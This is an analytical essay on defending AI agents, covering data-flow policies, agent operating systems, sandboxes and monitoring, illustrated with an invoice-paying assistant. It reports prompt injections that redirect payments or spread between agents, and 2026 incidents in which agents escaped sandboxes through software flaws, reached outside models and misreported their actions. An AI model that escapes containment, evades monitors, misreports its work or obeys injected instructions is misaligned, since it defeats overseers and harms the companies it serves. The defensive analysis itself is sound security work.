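*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such policies don't protect against a model's hallucinations or misunderstandings. In the FIDES experiments, for example, one task was to change a password if the bank account showed a suspicious transaction. The assistant saw a large amount, judged the transaction suspicious without opening the description, and changed the password. It had used only trusted data, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

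Fixed rules also run into difficulty when users ask an agent to follow a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that in one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, a document directed a payment. CaMeL's designers consider this outside the threats they set out to stop. Three other systems were left with the same kinds of exception, and the paper treats this as a limit of any defence that tracks where data came from. If an accountant types "do whatever this bill asks", she gives the bill's author authority over the payment, and tracking where the account number came from can't show that she didn't mean to.

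Confidentiality has a similar gap. FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call *explicit secrecy*, which means that if the assistant makes the same sequence of tool calls in two situations that differ only in secret data, an outsider must see the same effects. This stops the assistant from copying a confidential price into an email to a supplier. But the secret data might affect which calls the assistant makes. If it replies to suppliers quickly only when it has read in private mail that stocks are low, a supplier could infer this from a quick reply. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would block nearly every outgoing message after the assistant had read anything confidential.

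### Who writes the policies?

A general rule about trusted sources can cover many tools. Costa and colleagues needed only three policies for the 27 tools they restricted in AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues argue that two basic policies are enough for most practical purposes. One allows an action only if the agent decided to take it without reading untrusted data, and the other allows data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it.

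These policies take little work to set up because they don't depend on the business. They can stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but they don't include the €5,000 limit or the rule that a bill must match its purchase order. The company would have to add those itself.

The company would also have to label its data, which may be more work than writing the policies. In AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues counted 46 functions whose results need labels, compared with 28 policies for tools that change something. One result can need several labels. For example, a calendar event's description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it, and an invoice might contain an order number that the company issued and a delivery date that only the supplier vouches for.

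*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) treats the automatic translation of informal policies into checkable rules as an open problem. It cites ShieldAgent, a system that extracts 90.1% of the rules in policy documents. At that rate, the system would miss about five rules in a company handbook of 50, and somebody would have to read the whole handbook to find them.

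Fixed rules seem to work well once somebody has written them. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents. Another system, Agent-C, followed its rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks.

CaMeLoT also uses a model to help write rules, but limits what the model can write. The model reads the user's request and proposes requirements, each in one of ten fixed forms, such as "B only after A". Ordinary code rejects any proposal that names a nonexistent tool and translates the rest into temporal logic. This prevents malformed rules but can't detect a well-formed rule that differs from what the user meant, which is part of the wider difficulty of specifying harm.

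Bensalem and colleagues also object that no single layer of rules can certify that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their main example is a care robot that can check its instructions before it starts but has to reach the corridor to find out whether the way is clear. Similarly, a policy can compare an invoice with the purchase order as soon as the invoice arrives, but only the warehouse can later confirm that the paper was delivered. The company could handle this with a rule that delays payment until the warehouse has recorded the delivery.

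### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

When a policy refuses an action, the system can stop or ask a person. Asking lets many legitimate tasks continue but can cause approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, reply that critics have measured the drawbacks of these defences unfairly. Earlier studies compared a defended agent that never asked for approval with an undefended one that could do anything it liked. In practice, companies often make undefended agents ask for approval before every consequential action. A policy can show that some of these actions are safe, so it should reduce the number of approval requests.

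They also built a system called Prudentia on top of FIDES. It tells the model about the policies and labels in advance, so that the model can look for a plan that won't break them. It also has to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. They tested four designs on AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-5, without attacks:

| Design | Completed with any number of approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approvals for all completed tasks |
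|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that asks before every consequential action | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| Plain agent with labels | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7 |

With Prudentia, a person would have to approve about one action for every eleven completed tasks, compared with roughly three actions for every four tasks with the plain agent. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the plain agent did with all of its approvals.

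Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 43% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES, and needed about three times as many approvals. Weaker models apparently struggle to plan around the policies. Prudentia also uses much more text. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, its average cost was 3.9 cents, which is far less than a minute of an accountant's time but more than the 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the plain agent with labels.

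Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate action and stop every harmful one. They didn't study whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Seven requests are easier to read than 52, so fewer bad ones would probably get through. But if nearly all the requests are legitimate, the accountant could still get into the habit of clicking "approve".

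One of Prudentia's ways of reducing the number of approvals might make a careless click more harmful. If an email lists ten tasks, the accountant can *endorse* the email, which relabels it as trusted, and the assistant then carries out all ten without asking again. Her single approval also covers any instruction in the email that she overlooked. Endorsement makes sense for a short message from a colleague, but much less for a 40-page attachment from a supplier, where approving each payment separately would at least show her the amount and the recipient.

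Kolluri and colleagues accept that such policies can replace only approvals meant to stop attacks. The €5,000 limit also protects the company against ordinary mistakes, so the accountant would still have to check a large payment even if every value in it came from a trusted source.

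## Do agents need a new operating system?

If the company adds a second agent to answer customers and a third to order supplies, each one needs its own policy checks, approval list and log. Several groups of engineers would rather build these once, in a platform that all the agents share, much as an operating system handles files for every program on a computer. They often call this an agent operating system, though the main designs add to an ordinary operating system such as Linux or Windows rather than replace it.

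### AIOS

*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for an agent operating system from Rutgers University, mainly addresses agents competing for the same model. When many agents share a model on one graphics card, common frameworks send it prompts by trial and error. A prompt that doesn't fit in the card's memory fails, and the agent resends it until it succeeds. One agent can also delay all the others by sending too many prompts.

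AIOS adds a second kernel between the agents and the things they use. An agent no longer calls the model or a tool directly. It sends a request to AIOS, which splits the request into *system calls*, the usual term for a program's requests to a kernel. Several managers then deal with the calls:

- The scheduler keeps queues for the model, memory, storage and tools. It either serves calls in order of arrival or gives each one a short turn.
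- The context manager makes short turns possible. It interrupts the model in the middle of an answer, saves the work so far and resumes it later.
- The memory manager gives each agent's history a fixed block of memory. When the block is 80% full, it moves the less-used items to disk.
- The tool manager checks that each call's arguments have the right form, and limits how many copies of a tool run at once.
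- The access manager checks an agent's privilege group before the agent can read another agent's data. It also asks the user to confirm irreversible operations.

Only the access manager is mainly a safety measure. It could stop the customer-service agent from reading confidential mail in the invoice assistant's memory. Mei and colleagues give deleting, overwriting and changing privileges as examples of irreversible operations, so the company would presumably have to add payments to that list.

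The experiments were about speed. Mei and colleagues ran up to 250 agents at once on a single graphics card, with a model that could process only one prompt at a time. In one test, the agents worked on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems:

| Set-up | Total time | Average wait | 90% of waits were shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 min | 9.8 min | 11.0 min |
| AIOS, order of arrival | 74.2 min | 3.0 min | 5.0 min |
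| AIOS, short turns | 77.3 min | 3.2 min | 4.2 min |

The largest gain in any test was 2.1 times as many system calls per second. As the number of agents rose from 250 to 2,000, total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents when they used AIOS, and faster when they didn't. The gains came from queueing requests that would otherwise have failed. Servers such as vLLM already queue requests and process them in batches, so a company that uses one would probably gain much less.

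Agents with AIOS also solved slightly more tasks. The standard ReAct loop rose from 48.8% to 50.6% on HumanEval, a difference of three problems. Mei and colleagues attribute the programming gains to better-structured prompts. They attribute the gains on a tool-use benchmark to AIOS checking arguments and preventing conflicts between tool calls. A harness could improve its prompts and check arguments without a new kernel.

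None of these experiments tested the access manager. *LiteCUA* (2025), which presents a computer-operating agent built on AIOS, nevertheless lists AIOS among the developments showing that agent-specific environments are crucial for secure applications. These experiments can't support that claim, because Mei and colleagues didn't count unauthorised actions.

### What should a platform guarantee?

Steinder and Franke want engineers to agree on what an agent platform must guarantee before deciding how to build one. They compare today's agent platforms to Unix before POSIX, the standard that let a program run on different makers' versions of Unix. An agent written for the framework LangGraph doesn't run on its competitor CrewAI, and an auditor can't use one framework's tools to check permission rules written for another.

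They propose thirteen building blocks, which they derive from functions of operating systems and of Kubernetes. Six of them bear closely on the invoice assistant:

| Building block | What it might do for the invoice assistant | Status according to Steinder and Franke |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | Classify each call as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and hold irreversible calls for higher authorisation | Prototypes |
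| Identity and authorisation | Grant permissions according to the current task and the data the assistant has already read | Prototypes |
| Transactions and checkpoints | Compensate for the completed steps of a failed task | Prototypes |
| Orchestration | Stop the assistant when it plans in circles or spends too much | Undefined |
| Failure detection | Notice a false report that the bill is settled | Undefined |
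| Behavioural guardrails | Block forbidden calls and private data in messages | Undefined |

Steinder and Franke don't consider any of the thirteen finished. Six have prototypes but no complete specification, two have early proposals, and five still lack a precise meaning. They expect engineers to achieve only two soon by extending existing mechanisms: agent life cycle management and agent identity. The list itself is also unsettled, since their summary table includes transactions but omits the secure execution of generated code, which has its own section in the text.

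Guardrails are among the hardest parts of an agent operating system to build. SELinux, a security system for Linux, uses formal rules that definitively allow or deny each request. A guardrail for agents may have to judge whether a paragraph written to a supplier reveals confidential information. Steinder and Franke note that current products use models for such judgements, which makes the enforcement itself uncertain. They therefore still want people to check some actions.

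This fits poorly with their statement that reliability and safety are "infrastructure properties, not model properties". A platform can hold a payment of €1,840 until someone approves it, but it can't make the model read a blurred €1,340 correctly. Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark showed that the choice of model matters too.

Steinder and Franke's group at IBM has built part of the design as *rossoctl*, an open-source prototype that runs on Kubernetes in data centres. It places a small proxy beside each agent to intercept the agent's outgoing calls, check its identity and permissions, and record what happened. The same proxy works with agents from several frameworks. Steinder and Franke write that an agent's own code can't bypass these services, which is the first requirement for a reference monitor. But they report no attempts to bypass the services and no measurements.

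### Separating requests from actions

Some researchers compare a language model to a processor, and others to an operating system's kernel. Lin and colleagues compare it to a processor running an ordinary program, which can request anything but has to go through the kernel to use the hardware. They therefore divide their design into two planes. The probabilistic plane makes requests, and the deterministic plane decides which ones to permit and in what order, carries them out and logs them.

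On this view, AIOS mixes the planes because its kernel contains the model alongside the scheduler and the access manager. That could matter for security, since anything inside a kernel normally belongs to the trusted computing base. But AIOS still keeps some separation between them. It treats each model as a "core" to which the scheduler sends work, and the access manager decides by looking up an agent's group in a table, without using the model. Lin and colleagues' criticism therefore identifies an untidy boundary but doesn't demonstrate a weakness. They also write at one point that the model is the kernel in AIOS, which doesn't match the design that Mei and colleagues describe.

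Determinism is also a questionable basis for dividing work between models and ordinary code. Thinking Machines Lab made a model's answers repeatable, but a company wouldn't want that model to approve its own payments. Ordinary code is suitable for approving payments because people wrote its rules and can check them.

### One payment, from request to recovery

Suppose the paper supplier sends another bill, invoice 731, for €1,840. In a system that follows Lin and colleagues' rules, the payment might go like this:

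1. The model requests a payment of €1,840 to the paper supplier. This is only text, and nothing has happened at the bank.
2. Ordinary code looks for a *capability token*, a piece of data that proves the caller has a particular permission. The company might issue a token that covers payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers in its records. Without a valid token, the code refuses the request.
3. The code puts the request in a queue. If another agent has already asked to pay invoice 731, it refuses the duplicate.
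4. The code writes the intended payment to a log before it contacts the bank. Databases use a *write-ahead log* in the same way, so that a crash can't erase the evidence of an unfinished change.
5. The code sends the payment, logs the bank's answer and returns the answer to the model.

The log is most useful when something fails halfway. Suppose the connection breaks after the code has sent the payment but before the bank has replied. The money may or may not have moved, and sending the payment again might pay the bill twice. If the log contains a unique reference that the bank also stores, the code can use it to look up the payment at the bank. The code can also safely repeat the request if the bank ignores a second payment with the same reference. Engineers call such a request *idempotent*, and Lin and colleagues recommend designing tools this way. The recovery doesn't involve the model,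 which might otherwise write a new request with a new reference.

A completed payment for the wrong amount is harder to fix. Suppose the bill was really for €1,340. Lin and colleagues' rules pair every action that affects the outside world with a compensating action, which the system carries out if the task fails. Here that might mean asking the supplier to return €500. But the task appears to have succeeded because the bank accepted the payment, so somebody has to notice the error before compensation can start.

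Some actions, such as paying a fraudster, have no compensating action. Steinder and Franke's classification handles these cases better because it includes irreversible actions and requires higher authorisation before they happen.

Lin and colleagues argue that the deterministic plane's log alone is enough to reconstruct what an agent did, because every action with an outside effect passes through that plane. As with any reference monitor, this is true only if the agent cannot bypass it.

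Lin and colleagues cite practitioners' and vendors' reports as evidence that the separation is necessary, though they acknowledge that these reports are not peer-reviewed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that engineers use AI for about 60% of their work but can fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks. They attribute this gap to having two planes and expect it to last, rejecting the explanation that models aren't yet capable enough. The figures fit either explanation. If better models led engineers to delegate more while the controls stayed the same, the two-plane explanation would look weaker.

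### openEuler's agent platform

openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started, is closer to a finished product. Its July 2026 release added a lightweight sandbox for agents and stayed on version 6.6 of the Linux kernel, according to It's FOSS's *openEuler New Releases Come With a Heavy Dose of AI and Agents* (2026). In November, the project presented a broader platform at a conference in Beijing. It's FOSS (2026), a Linux news site, describes two layers. The Agent Kernel provides basic system functions, while the Agent Service offers sandboxes, memory, session management and a gateway for tools.

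The sandbox figures come from openEuler's own tests:

- A sandbox can start in as little as 20 milliseconds.
- The platform reached a density of more than 2,000 sandboxes, presumably on one server.
- In a separate test, it launched 100,000 sandboxes within 10 seconds.

It's FOSS also reports gains from two other services. One reuses a model's stored calculations for text it has already processed, which reportedly multiplies throughput by 1.5 to 3 and cuts the wait for the first token by 30% to 70%. The other retrieves relevant information from earlier work, which reportedly multiplies success rates by 1.5 to 3 and cuts token costs by 30% to 70%. Identical ranges for such different services suggest a copying error or rounded marketing figures. The article is promotional and doesn't specify the hardware or tasks behind any of these numbers.

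Fast sandboxes could improve safety indirectly. The company could open each attachment in a new sandbox and discard the sandbox afterward, so that a malicious file couldn't affect the next one. At 20 milliseconds per sandbox, this would be practical even for millions of files. For forty invoices a day, a sandbox that took several seconds to start would work just as well.

openEuler's database service might help more with mistakes. It can create a separate branch of a database, which shares the original data but keeps its own changes. The invoice assistant could update supplier records on a branch, and an accountant could compare it with the original before merging the changes. This would protect the records from a bad update, but it couldn't reverse a payment. It's FOSS's *SuperPoD OS and Agentic Infra Take Center Stage at openEuler Summit 2026* (2026) lists a talk by Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery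 company, on using openEuler to sandbox agents, so interest extends beyond the project itself. None of these articles reports a test of whether the platform prevents harmful actions.

### Running an agent as an ordinary process

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) argues that mature operating systems already provide much of what agent frameworks rebuild. It calls AIOS and similar systems "pseudo-OS middleware" because their agents are typically objects or threads inside one ordinary process. Only the framework's own code keeps these agents apart. If each agent were a separate process, the kernel and the processor would stop it from reading another agent's memory.

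Quine therefore runs every agent as a POSIX process and uses existing Unix features for each part of it:

| Part of the agent | Unix feature |
|---|---|
| Identity | Process number |
| Task | Command-line arguments |
| Material to work on | Standard input |
| Result | Standard output |
| Report of success or failure | Exit status, a number from 0 to 255 |
| Long-term memory | Files |
| Delegation | Starting another process |

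The program has about 5,700 lines of code, including the connections to several model providers. Its four tools let the model run a shell command, start other agents, restart with an empty context, or exit. An administrator can stop an agent or limit its memory with the same commands that work on any other process.

Quine gives the model a shell with all the permissions of the account it runs under. But an administrator could use the same Unix features to protect the company's money by running the assistant under one user account and a short payment program under another. Only the payment program's account could read the bank login. The assistant would send its requests to the payment program, which would check the supplier, the amount and any approval, and then write to a log that the assistant's account can't change. This would provide most of what Lin and colleagues want from a deterministic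 plane, using decades-old methods.

Ke tested whether Quine works but did not test its safety. In one run, an agent with only eight turns had to find an unusual file among 1,000. It started ten other agents, which started 25 more, and they divided the search. In another test, agents answered questions about texts of up to 279,000 tokens. Quine read the texts in pieces, restarting with an empty context when necessary, and succeeded on all eight samples. Loading each text whole failed on five of the eight. Ke presents these runs as showing that Quine is feasible and does not claim that it performs better than other frameworks.

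Some Unix conventions fit agents badly. A shell script can be written to run a command only if the previous one reports success through its exit status. In Quine, the model chooses the exit status. If the assistant reports success without paying the bill, the script continues as if the bill had been paid. Steinder and Franke raise the same problem of false status reports. A separate payment program would avoid it because ordinary code would set the exit status.

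The kernel also doesn't count tokens or the money an agent spends with a model provider, so Quine needs its own limits on turns and context length. Quine keeps the task and the input material in separate channels, though the model still receives both as text. Ke says this separation may reduce the risk of manipulation but doesn't guarantee security.

Ke names two further gaps. File permissions determine what an agent may open, but not what is relevant to its task. Processes also provide no good way to undo an agent's actions while keeping what it learned from them. If the invoice assistant damages the supplier records and an administrator restores everything to its earlier state, the assistant also loses its notes on what went wrong and may repeat the mistake. Ke leaves both problems to future work.

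AIOS and Quine are less opposed than Ke's criticism suggests, because they address different problems. AIOS shares one local model among hundreds of agents. The Linux scheduler can't do this by itself, since it divides up processor time and has no information about prompts. Quine sends its prompts to a remote provider, which manages its own queues.

### Would it prevent bad payments?

None of these five designs comes with a test that compares harmful actions with and without the platform. The available evidence concerns individual safeguards or complete agents. In the FIDES experiments, policies eliminated all the attacks the researchers counted, and in Mellafe Zuvic's test, a policy check stopped a payout that LangChain's default code would have made. Both safeguards were ordinary code and needed no agent operating system. When Pirch and colleagues attacked complete agents, the security-focused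 IronClaw stopped nine of sixteen attacks and OpenClaw stopped none. But the two products differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which feature was responsible.

A better test would run the same model on the same invoices in three setups: a plain harness, separate user accounts with a hand-written payment check, and an agent operating system. It would count bad payments, completed tasks and requests for approval in each. The comparison between the last two would be the most informative, because a platform that beat only the plain harness would show that checks help but not that they belong in a new platform.

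For now, the best argument for a shared platform is that developers often leave safeguards out. A platform could apply the same payment check to every agent by default, including those whose developers never thought about payments. However, an error in that check would affect every agent that relied on it. A company with one invoice assistant could probably manage with separate accounts and a payment program. A company with hundreds of agents from different teams would have a stronger reason to want the platform, provided it also pays someone to maintain and test it.

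## Can sandboxes and separate hardware contain an agent?

A separate payment program protects the company's bank login only as long as the invoice assistant can't get into that program's account. The risk is greatest when the assistant opens a malicious attachment or runs a script it has just written. Engineers confine such code in a sandbox, and how well the sandbox contains it depends largely on what the code still shares with the *host*, the computer it runs on.

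### What each form of isolation shares with the host

Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, gives games from unknown developers as an example of programs worth confining. Engineers have four main ways to do it:

| Form | What the program shares with the host | What must work for the boundary to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, hardware and often many files | The host's kernel and the list of restrictions |
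| Container | Kernel and hardware | The host's kernel and the software that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine | Hardware | The software that imitates a computer, and the processor |
| Separate machine | A network connection, if there is one | The network equipment and every program that accepts the machine's output |

In a process sandbox, the program runs on the host's operating system, and the kernel blocks certain requests, such as writing outside one folder. A container also gives the program its own set of files and network settings. Both depend on the host's kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. No computer runs all of them, but a flaw in any part the program can reach might let it escape. Security engineers call the reachable part the *attack surface*.

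A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that imitates the computer. Google's *Code Sandboxing* lists an intermediate option, gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary application.

Companies use different kinds of sandbox for different products. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, a process sandbox for its programming agent on users' own computers, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. OpenAI also chose a process sandbox for Codex. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have heavily customised their laptops, and copying such a set-up into a container takes work.

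Designers also have to decide what goes inside the sandbox. In what Willison calls an external sandbox, only the code an agent runs goes inside, while the agent itself stays outside. A malicious attachment then can't reach the harness or its records, but the sandbox doesn't confine the agent's other tools.

NVIDIA's security testers recommend a separate kernel, but they give three other controls higher priority. Their *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary websites, writes outside the agent's workspace, and writes to configuration files. A process sandbox can enforce all three controls.

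Running an agent on a separate machine doesn't fully isolate it if people use its output on other machines. If the assistant produces a spreadsheet containing harmful code, the computer of an accountant who opens it may run that code. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by security researchers, argues that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. The researchers had presented seven cases in which sandboxed programming tools escaped through trusted software outside their sandboxes. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in Codex, where a program outside the sandbox may later run a file that the agent altered inside it.

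### Misconfigured boundaries and boundaries that failed

The incidents of 2026 showed that isolation can be missing, can fail, or can hold without preventing harm. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that agents at OpenAI got through previously unknown flaws in the software guarding their only permitted route to the network, whereas the Anthropic and Google incidents involved an outside vendor's test environment that turned out to have direct internet access. Someone talked Meta's Muse into disclosing the contents of its file system, and it apparently didn't have to leave its container to do so.

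A misconfigured boundary is usually easy to detect. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with the vendor. Trying to open any public website from inside the environment should have revealed the mistake before the first test. Instead, as Willison recounts, Anthropic found it by reviewing 141,006 past runs, six of which had affected real organisations.

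Such a check would not have revealed OpenAI's problem, because the boundary had the intended settings but its code contained flaws that the company didn't know about. Finding such flaws takes either a long search or an attack.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a platform that combines a software sandbox with monitoring on a separate processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes three layers. The application layer contains the model, its tools and its data. The runtime layer runs the agent and enforces access rules. The infrastructure layer supplies the hardware and network.

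The platform requires little of the application layer. NVIDIA leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can access.

The runtime layer uses OpenShell, an open-source program that runs each agent in its own sandbox. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that an agent can reach the network only through a component called the supervisor. The supervisor denies any request that its rules don't permit. These rules can allow some uses of a service and block others, so the invoice assistant might be able to read supplier records but not change them.

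An agent can ask the supervisor for more access. Before the change takes effect, a prover (software based on formal logic) works out what the new rules would permit. This helps when a new rule that looks harmless combines with an older one to allow too much.

OpenShell also lets an agent use a service without seeing the password for it. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how this works in a similar sandbox from Amazon's cloud division, AWS:

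1. The agent receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key.
2. It puts the placeholder in its request.
3. A gateway outside the sandbox checks the request against the rules.
4. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

If a stranger's email tricked the invoice assistant into revealing everything in its sandbox, the stranger would get a placeholder key that works nowhere else. But the gateway would still attach the company's real key to any payment request that the rules allow, so the method protects the key from theft but can't ensure that the assistant uses it properly.

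The infrastructure layer uses Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 chip. This chip is a *data processing unit*, which handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor. In NVIDIA's design for its Vera Rubin systems, the chip sits between the model and the server that runs the agent, so all messages between the agent and the model pass through it. If the agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it. Sentry is optional and needs supported hardware, whereas OpenShell also runs on other makers' processors.

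### What the separate chip adds

An agent that escapes its sandbox and gains full control of the server could switch off any monitoring software there or alter its logs. NVIDIA says BlueField runs in its own trusted domain, isolated from the host system, so control of the server shouldn't give the agent control of the chip. Earlier records would survive, and the company could still cut the connection.

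The chip's position also makes it an effective off switch. If Sentry blocks the next call to the model, the agent can't choose another action. But scripts the agent has already started may continue to run, and blocking one model achieves less if the agent can reach another, as an OpenAI agent did in September when it reached an outside chatbot during a training run.

Both layers could still fail together in several situations:

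- The rules are wrong. Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia is touting a software tool to contain runaway AI* notes that the organisations deploying the agents have to write the rules themselves. If those rules allow the assistant to pay any account, neither OpenShell nor Sentry has grounds to stop a payment to a stranger.
- The action is permitted but mistaken. A payment for a misread amount looks normal in the network traffic and in the sandbox.
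- Someone steals an administrator's login that controls both layers.
- A flaw affects code that both layers use. They come from one company, so this is more likely than with two unrelated products.

Sentry is also supposed to inspect an agent's reasoning, the text that a model writes before it acts, though HotHardware points out that NVIDIA has published few details. The inspection would be less useful if that text were misleading, and NVIDIA (2026) notes that some agents in the summer's incidents misreported what they had done.

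### How well has anyone tested it?

NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to gain write access to a protected code repository. It ran ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about the agents' requests and wrongly approved one malformed request that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting rule before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

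The single mistake shows why it helps to have ordinary code check a model's decision. The test as a whole is weaker evidence. It lasted nine hours, whereas OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and found one in late May. The model made one mistake in 416 decisions, or 0.24%, but its error rate on dangerous requests could be much higher if most of the 416 requests were harmless. The reported test was also of OpenShell, so it isn't evidence about Sentry.

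NVIDIA says it developed the platform partly because of reports of agents escaping. The claim that the platform would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face is a prediction, and no independent team seems to have tested it in the two months after the launch. OpenAI's agents also had only one permitted route to the network, and that route failed because of flaws in the software guarding it. OpenShell's supervisor plays a similar role, so its value depends on whether its code is more secure.

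Strands Box sends an agent's commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can forbid messages to outsiders once the agent has read customer data. Enforcing such rules requires complex code that interprets commands and network traffic. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that this code enlarges the trusted computing base, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules.

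If the company gives the assistant direct access to a folder, the operating system still enforces the folder's limits, but Strands Box doesn't record what the assistant reads there in the shared history. A rule that blocks outgoing email after the assistant reads confidential mail therefore wouldn't take effect if the mail was in that folder.

### Green's two camps

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assesses a dispute between security engineers and researchers in *alignment*, the work of making a model's aims match what people intend. He says that many security engineers think working sandboxes already exist and AI companies failed to build them properly, while alignment researchers reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will escape any sandbox, so its aims must be harmless in the first place.

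Green agrees with the security engineers about what has happened so far. He notes that a team at OpenAI saw unexpected activity in late May but did nothing until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. OpenAI then rebuilt the server without installing a Linux fix that had been available for weeks. Green concludes that nobody can tell from this episode whether good containment would have worked.

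Others put it more strongly. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped from a sandbox like OpenAI's. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. He recommends a scale for comparing sandboxes:

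| Strength | What enforces the restriction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the confined program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator can reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, with restrictions that nobody can lift once they apply |
| 4 | The structure of the system |

The scale would help a company detect weak designs. For example, a network limit that works only if the assistant chooses to use a certain setting would score 1. But a high score reflects the type of mechanism and is little evidence that its code is free of flaws. A restriction that the Linux kernel enforces scores 3 even if a flaw in the kernel lets programs bypass the restriction.

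Green is less optimistic about the future of sandboxes because useful agents need information. Even if a perfect sandbox forced all traffic through a single point, somebody would still have to check that traffic. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who explains how hard this is in training. A model may need hundreds of tools, and thousands of researchers keep changing the environments it works in. Each change can undermine an assumption the security team relied on.

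Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so Green expects companies to use other models as "wardens". This makes containment depend on alignment again, because the company has to trust the warden. He also thinks a warden needs at least some of the intelligence of the agent it guards. As evidence of the difficulty, he cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, when reviewing agents' records, often uncritically adopted the agents' viewpoint.

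This argument is strongest for training runs and general-purpose agents. The invoice assistant has much less traffic to check, and comparing an account number with the company's records takes no intelligence. Its emails to suppliers are harder to check because a harmless-looking sentence can contain confidential information. The company could keep the warden's task small by using ordinary code to handle payments and having staff or a model review only the emails.

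### Agents that never leave their sandboxes

Green worries most about obedient agents. In production, agents read text from many outsiders, and some of that text may contain instructions. If one agent passes these to another, the instructions can spread while every agent stays inside its sandbox. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

At the company with three agents, a harmful instruction might reach the customer-service agent by email and then the invoice assistant through an internal message. Trend Micro, a security company, praises OpenShell's sandbox but objects that OpenShell doesn't inspect messages between agents, so one compromised agent can mislead the rest. Separate channels for instructions and data, as in multi-CaMeL, address this problem more directly than stronger isolation does.

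Isolation can also leave a single agent with too much authority. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym's agent that had permission to use the booking service, but its permissions didn't specify whose reservation it could change. As with payments through the bank connection, only software that handles the bookings can distinguish one person's reservation from another's.

Green says sandboxes remain necessary. They reduce the number of routes someone has to watch, which makes rules and monitoring more practical.

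### What isolation prevents an agent from doing

Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubts that NVIDIA has settled how to balance security against usefulness. He told the Associated Press, in an article the Los Angeles Times published, that NVIDIA's software could block useful actions and that only case studies can show how well the balance works.

OpenAI's choices for Codex illustrate his concern. By default, Codex can change files in its workspace but has no network access, so its commands can't upload stolen data, but they also can't download the software libraries that many programs need. Codex can read most of the user's other files, because compilers and similar tools depend on files scattered across the computer. OpenAI accepts that some of the files Codex can read may contain passwords.

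The accounts department would face the same kind of choice with the invoice assistant. With no network access, the assistant could safely read attachments but couldn't look up an unfamiliar company in a public register. If the department allowed it to visit that register, a stranger would have one more way to put text in front of the model. If the department allowed every website, the assistant could investigate almost anything but could also leak almost any data it had access to.

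Useful agents also create pressure to loosen the limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now does so routinely.

That may be reasonable for Anthropic, whose engineers can restore an internal service. A company should be more cautious about payments, because a lower error rate doesn't help it recover money paid to a fraudster. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) describes the general difficulty as restricting an agent's permissions while letting it do many privileged things.

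### When flaws become cheap to find

Every boundary except an unplugged machine relies on software, and people wrote nearly all of that software. Large programs contain undiscovered mistakes. For decades this was tolerable partly because a skilled specialist could need months to find a way out of a well-maintained virtual machine, and few targets justified the expense.

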